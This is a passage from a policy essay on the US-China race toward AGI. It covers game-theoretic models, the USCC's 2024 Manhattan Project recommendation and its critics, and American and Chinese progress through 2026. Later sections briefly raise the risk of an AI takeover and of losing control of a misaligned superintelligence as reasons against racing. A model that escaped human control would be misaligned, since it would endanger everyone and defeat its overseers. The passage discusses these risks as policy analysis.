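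Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even imperfect inspections would be enough. The result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff of 2. Aschenbrenner believes that a winner with a comfortable lead could manage the dangers, which would make winning alone worth more. If states value it above 10, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

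In another of their examples, which is closer to how officials might reason, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds superintelligence. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building it to less than 10% would reverse the decision, even if inspectors could never reduce that chance to zero.

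Rendall and colleagues also question whether Washington would use a lead to work on safety, given how little concern they think the Trump administration has shown about alignment. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project regardless of who was in office, but he admitted that it might not be competent. His critics would rather have the United States share its alignment research, much as it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing could help even without a treaty, though it would do less to relieve the fear of coming second.

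### The American lead in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

A six-month delay would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead. If the lead were four months, the smallest gap Epoch AI measured, the delay would put the United States two months behind. Even the largest gap it measured is well short of the two-year lead Aschenbrenner called healthy. But these figures compare released models, and his plan depends on the best systems each country has, released or not.

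The lead also varies by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. The headline was overstated, because British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By September, though, an American developer had judged that a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, could build cyberattack tools about as well as an American model that had been deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee described this in a joint report in November and concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

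Other estimates make the countries look almost level. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between their top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). This is compatible with a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. The gap may also be widening again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could slip as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

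Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House committee found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest outputs from American models, and that much of China's apparent progress depended on this. Aschenbrenner was right that China would copy, but he worried mostly about spies stealing algorithms and weights. Distillation requires only access to the product, so securing the laboratories wouldn't stop it. It also affects his case for a lead, because a rival that learns largely by copying will slow down when the leader stops releasing models. A six-month American pause might therefore shorten the lead by less than six months.

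Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong to expect that open models, which anyone can download and run, would end up a couple of years behind closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI (2026). *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), drafted with AI assistance, argues that this weakens the case for an arms race, since secrecy only delays a rival by months. One reader replied that open models were still too far behind to make the race less urgent. Four months is enough if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months can be decisive, but if a decisive lead takes years, as in his Gulf War comparison, neither country has had one.

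### Washington's hold on the laboratories

Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less "voluntarily", into a national project, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The government did increase its control over the laboratories in 2026, but in a different way.

In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing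 requirement.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Aschenbrenner foresaw that the government would step in and that companies would "volunteer" under pressure. But he dismissed licensing as a "category error", and Washington has so far come closer to licensing than to a Manhattan Project, though his deadline of 2027 or 2028 hasn't passed. For now the laboratories are still separate, competing companies, and any that paused for safety could lose its place to another American company before China caught up.

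## The call for a Manhattan Project for AGI (2024)

Five months after Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over the development of superintelligence, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to start a project of that kind. Congress created the USCC in October 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for American national security. The commission can only recommend laws. All twelve commissioners voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which has 32 recommendations, and the one on AGI came first among the ten they considered most important.

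They asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, among others. It would also direct the secretary of defence to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others, so a chip maker might have to serve the project ahead of its commercial customers. The recommendation includes no budget, deadline or lead agency.

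Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in February 2025 that the government would work through contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Such contracts would be a looser arrangement than the merged national laboratory Aschenbrenner had in mind. Kuiken left the details to the executive branch.

The commissioners defined AGI in two different ways. They wrote that it means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet just the first definition, because the second comes close to describing superintelligence. Congress would need to know which one it was paying for. The choice also affects the case for the project, because the usual arguments for a decisive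 advantage are about superintelligence.

### The case for going first

The USCC's commissioners explain their reasoning in the report's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. They argue that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, particularly where there is a first-mover advantage. They cite a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and they expect AI to matter in a war in the Indo-Pacific. China is spending heavily to dominate such technologies, so the commissioners want the United States to stay ahead.

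This is closer to structural realism than NSCAI's argument was, since a shift in the balance of power would worry Washington no matter who governed China. A race for AGI would follow only if AGI gave a lasting advantage to whoever built it first, but the commissioners don't try to show this. Their best example of such an advantage is Nvidia's. Programmers build AI applications with CUDA, software that Nvidia designed for its own chips. The more chips Nvidia sells, the more programmers learn CUDA, and the more they depend on Nvidia's chips.

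The commissioners warn that the rival system Huawei is building may eventually work, because the company has done something similar with phones. In 2019 the United States cut Huawei off from Google's licensed version of Android. By 2024 Huawei's replacement, which Western critics had dismissed, was running on more than 900 million devices. The commissioners' own example suggests that a latecomer with a large home market and state support can overcome a first-mover advantage.

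The commissioners also found that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, while each country had some advantages in data. Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67% of the world's cloud market, compared with about 8% for the three largest Chinese providers. But the commissioners pointed out that national security uses need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does, so China could be short of chips and still have enough for its military.

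A country that is ahead may still want to go faster. Aschenbrenner wanted a longer lead so that the United States would have time to pause for safety. The commissioners don't say how long a lead they want or what they would use it for.

Kuiken gave Axios a different reason for urgency. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could reveal surprisingly advanced capabilities at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just impressed Washington with its models, so it was reasonable to plan for such a surprise. But a government can prepare for one by watching more closely, protecting its laboratories and keeping computing power in reserve. Kuiken's argument also isn't evidence that China is racing, because it would apply equally if China were not.

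The commissioners' history of Chinese policy suggests that a publicly declared American race to AGI might provoke China to speed up its own development, as critics said of Aschenbrenner's essays. The commissioners write that China's technology drives have often grown out of a fear of domination by more advanced powers, and they mention Project 596, which produced China's atomic bomb in 1964. After Google's AlphaGo beat China's top Go player in May 2017, Chinese commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", and the government published its national AI plan two months later. American export controls held back China's chip industry but also spurred it to develop faster.

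### Whether China is racing to AGI

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence in the commission's nearly 800-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely argued that China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI wasn't a plan to build AGI. He saw its target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 as ordinary industrial growth.

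One reader replied that a public plan from 2017 is almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now, and that if they had decided to race, they had probably done so recently. Lovely agreed that public statements deserve some suspicion, but thought it significant that a commission with this job had found no better evidence. The commissioners receive secret briefings and can put what they learn in a classified annex, which weakens his inference. Still, the public report doesn't support the claim Helberg made publicly.

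Lovely also listed factual errors. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, call OpenAI, a company, a "closed model", and confuse ChatGPT with the models behind it. The reader thought these were quibbles, since someone can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI matters. Lovely answered that somebody who knew the subject should have read a draft before the commission called for an arms race. The mistakes are a good reason not to rely on the commissioners' technical judgement, but they have little bearing on what China is doing.

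Lovely compared the claim about China to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large build-up. It later emerged that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. The comparison is a fair warning about acting on unsupported claims, but the cases differ. The USCC said the United States was ahead and feared losing that lead. A dispute about what a government intends is also harder to settle than one about how many missiles it has.

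Better evidence has appeared since. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank set up by former NSCAI chair Eric Schmidt, pointed to two Chinese programmes that openly aim at AGI. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Some Chinese companies have the same goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective.

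These examples show that some people in China are trying to build AGI, but not that China has a crash programme, which would need far more money and computing power than a research institute usually has. According to the same memo, private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times higher in the United States than in China.

On the other side, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) has since described a similar strategy, in which China spreads cheap open models through its factories, logistics and robotics and collects real-world data from their use. That data could give China advantages that American companies would struggle to match, even with better models. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November 2026 that China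 also gives its models away, with state support, to make other countries dependent on them.

All of this could be true even if China is not far behind in capability. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. But strong models are useful both for automating factories and for reaching AGI, so having them is little evidence of which goal Beijing cares about more.

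Judging by the public evidence, the Chinese state appears to be competing hard to spread AI through its economy, while some of its companies and institutes pursue AGI. There is no good public evidence of a state-led sprint to AGI, but a race could happen without one. American companies were already competing to build AGI in 2024 without a national programme, and Chinese companies could do the same without an order from Beijing. In that case, though, an American Manhattan Project would be a response to commercial competition, and Washington would have less reason to assume that Beijing had already rejected restraint.

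### What the commissioners said about safety

The AGI recommendation doesn't mention safety. It would require no tests of the systems it funded, pay for no alignment research and give nobody the authority to stop the project. The chapter's other recommendations cover biotechnology, quantum technology, investors and Chinese-made equipment such as humanoid robots and batteries. They address dangers from Chinese technology but not from American AI.

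When Axios asked Kuiken whether people might lose control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". His preference makes sense if AGI's owner can control it, but it doesn't help if nobody can, since a misaligned American system could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

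Randall Schriver, then vice chair of the USCC, told Axios that the Trump administration wasn't "completely allergic" to regulation and that he would worry more about American complacency. NSCAI had at least written a chapter on testing, and Aschenbrenner had tried to explain how a lead could allow time for safety work, but the USCC called for a race without doing either.

### Three responses to the idea

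In a memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project went further than the USCC and proposed running several Manhattan-style programmes at once. It argued that AGI doesn't depend on hardware alone, so the government could try more than one approach. One programme would build a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge. The National Security Council would also prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals had turned into weapons against the United States. The memo's main aim was American dominance, though it also recommended international cooperation on AGI security, including joint research.

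If the United States can prepare to sabotage a rival's AGI, its rivals can do the same. Schmidt made this argument himself two months later in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They warn that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes that other powers will accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a catastrophe, without trying to prevent either. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They think this threat already deters any state from bidding for dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike.

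*The Manhattan Trap* had made a similar point about preventive attack, but sabotage is a more plausible threat than open war because a state can do it quietly and in small steps. Sabotage would also threaten private laboratories, so the United States couldn't avoid it just by leaving AGI to companies. A national project would increase the risk mainly by removing any doubt about what Washington intended. The argument's weakness is that deterrence requires each side to notice in time that the other is close to AGI, and progress inside a laboratory is much harder to see than a missile launch.

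Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the critics who later wrote with Rendall, challenge the case for racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They find that it rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They also present a safety argument for racing that the USCC never used. Researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to align them, in which case slowing down would also delay alignment research.

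They argue that even if all four assumptions are true, racing may not be in a country's interest, because it raises the risk of an AI takeover, of misuse by whoever controls AGI and of preventive war. It could also bring a series of disruptions that society can't absorb, or a gradual loss of human control as competition pushes people to hand more decisions to machines. These dangers depend on different premises, so a reason to doubt one isn't a reason to dismiss the rest. They then question the second and fourth assumptions, and conclude that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, offers most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

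They represent the racers' view with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. The expected payoff from racing is then higher by 2 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. Washington should therefore race whether or not China does, and the argument over Helberg's claim hardly matters. But if the extra danger a country creates by hurrying lowers its payoff by *c*, holding back becomes better when *c* is greater than 2 − *p*. That means *c* must exceed 1.1 if there is a 90% chance that China will hold back, and 1.9 if there is a 10% chance. Evidence about China therefore matters most to people who take the dangers of AGI seriously, and the USCC offered little on either China or those dangers.

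### What Washington did next

The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but did not take up the proposal for a Manhattan Project. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the plan's statement that the United States and its allies must win. The plan relies mostly on lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American technology.

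The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest the US government has come to a Manhattan Project for AI. The order compares the mission to the original in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models to speed up research, but it doesn't make AGI the goal.

The USCC didn't publicly renew its call the following year. None of the ten key recommendations in its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) mentions an AGI programme, although one, on competition in advanced technology, is classified. On AI, the commissioners asked Congress to let China rent the most advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them. They proposed "Quantum First" by 2030 as the national goal. To justify it, they wrote that they presumed China was "actively racing" to build quantum computers able to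 break encryption and was probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had used the same kind of reasoning for AGI without openly calling it a presumption. The commissioners also wanted the State Department to coordinate with allies on arms control for autonomous weapons, which the 2024 AGI proposal had left out.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises its 30 recommendations. The commissioners want independent security checks before anyone uses Chinese open models in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings. They also want companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme, which suggests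 that the commissioners no longer recommend one, though a short news report could have left it out.

Kuiken's emphasis has changed. In August 2026, when the commission published a study of how China uses data, he told Reuters that a national data strategy was its most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile account on a Chinese news site.
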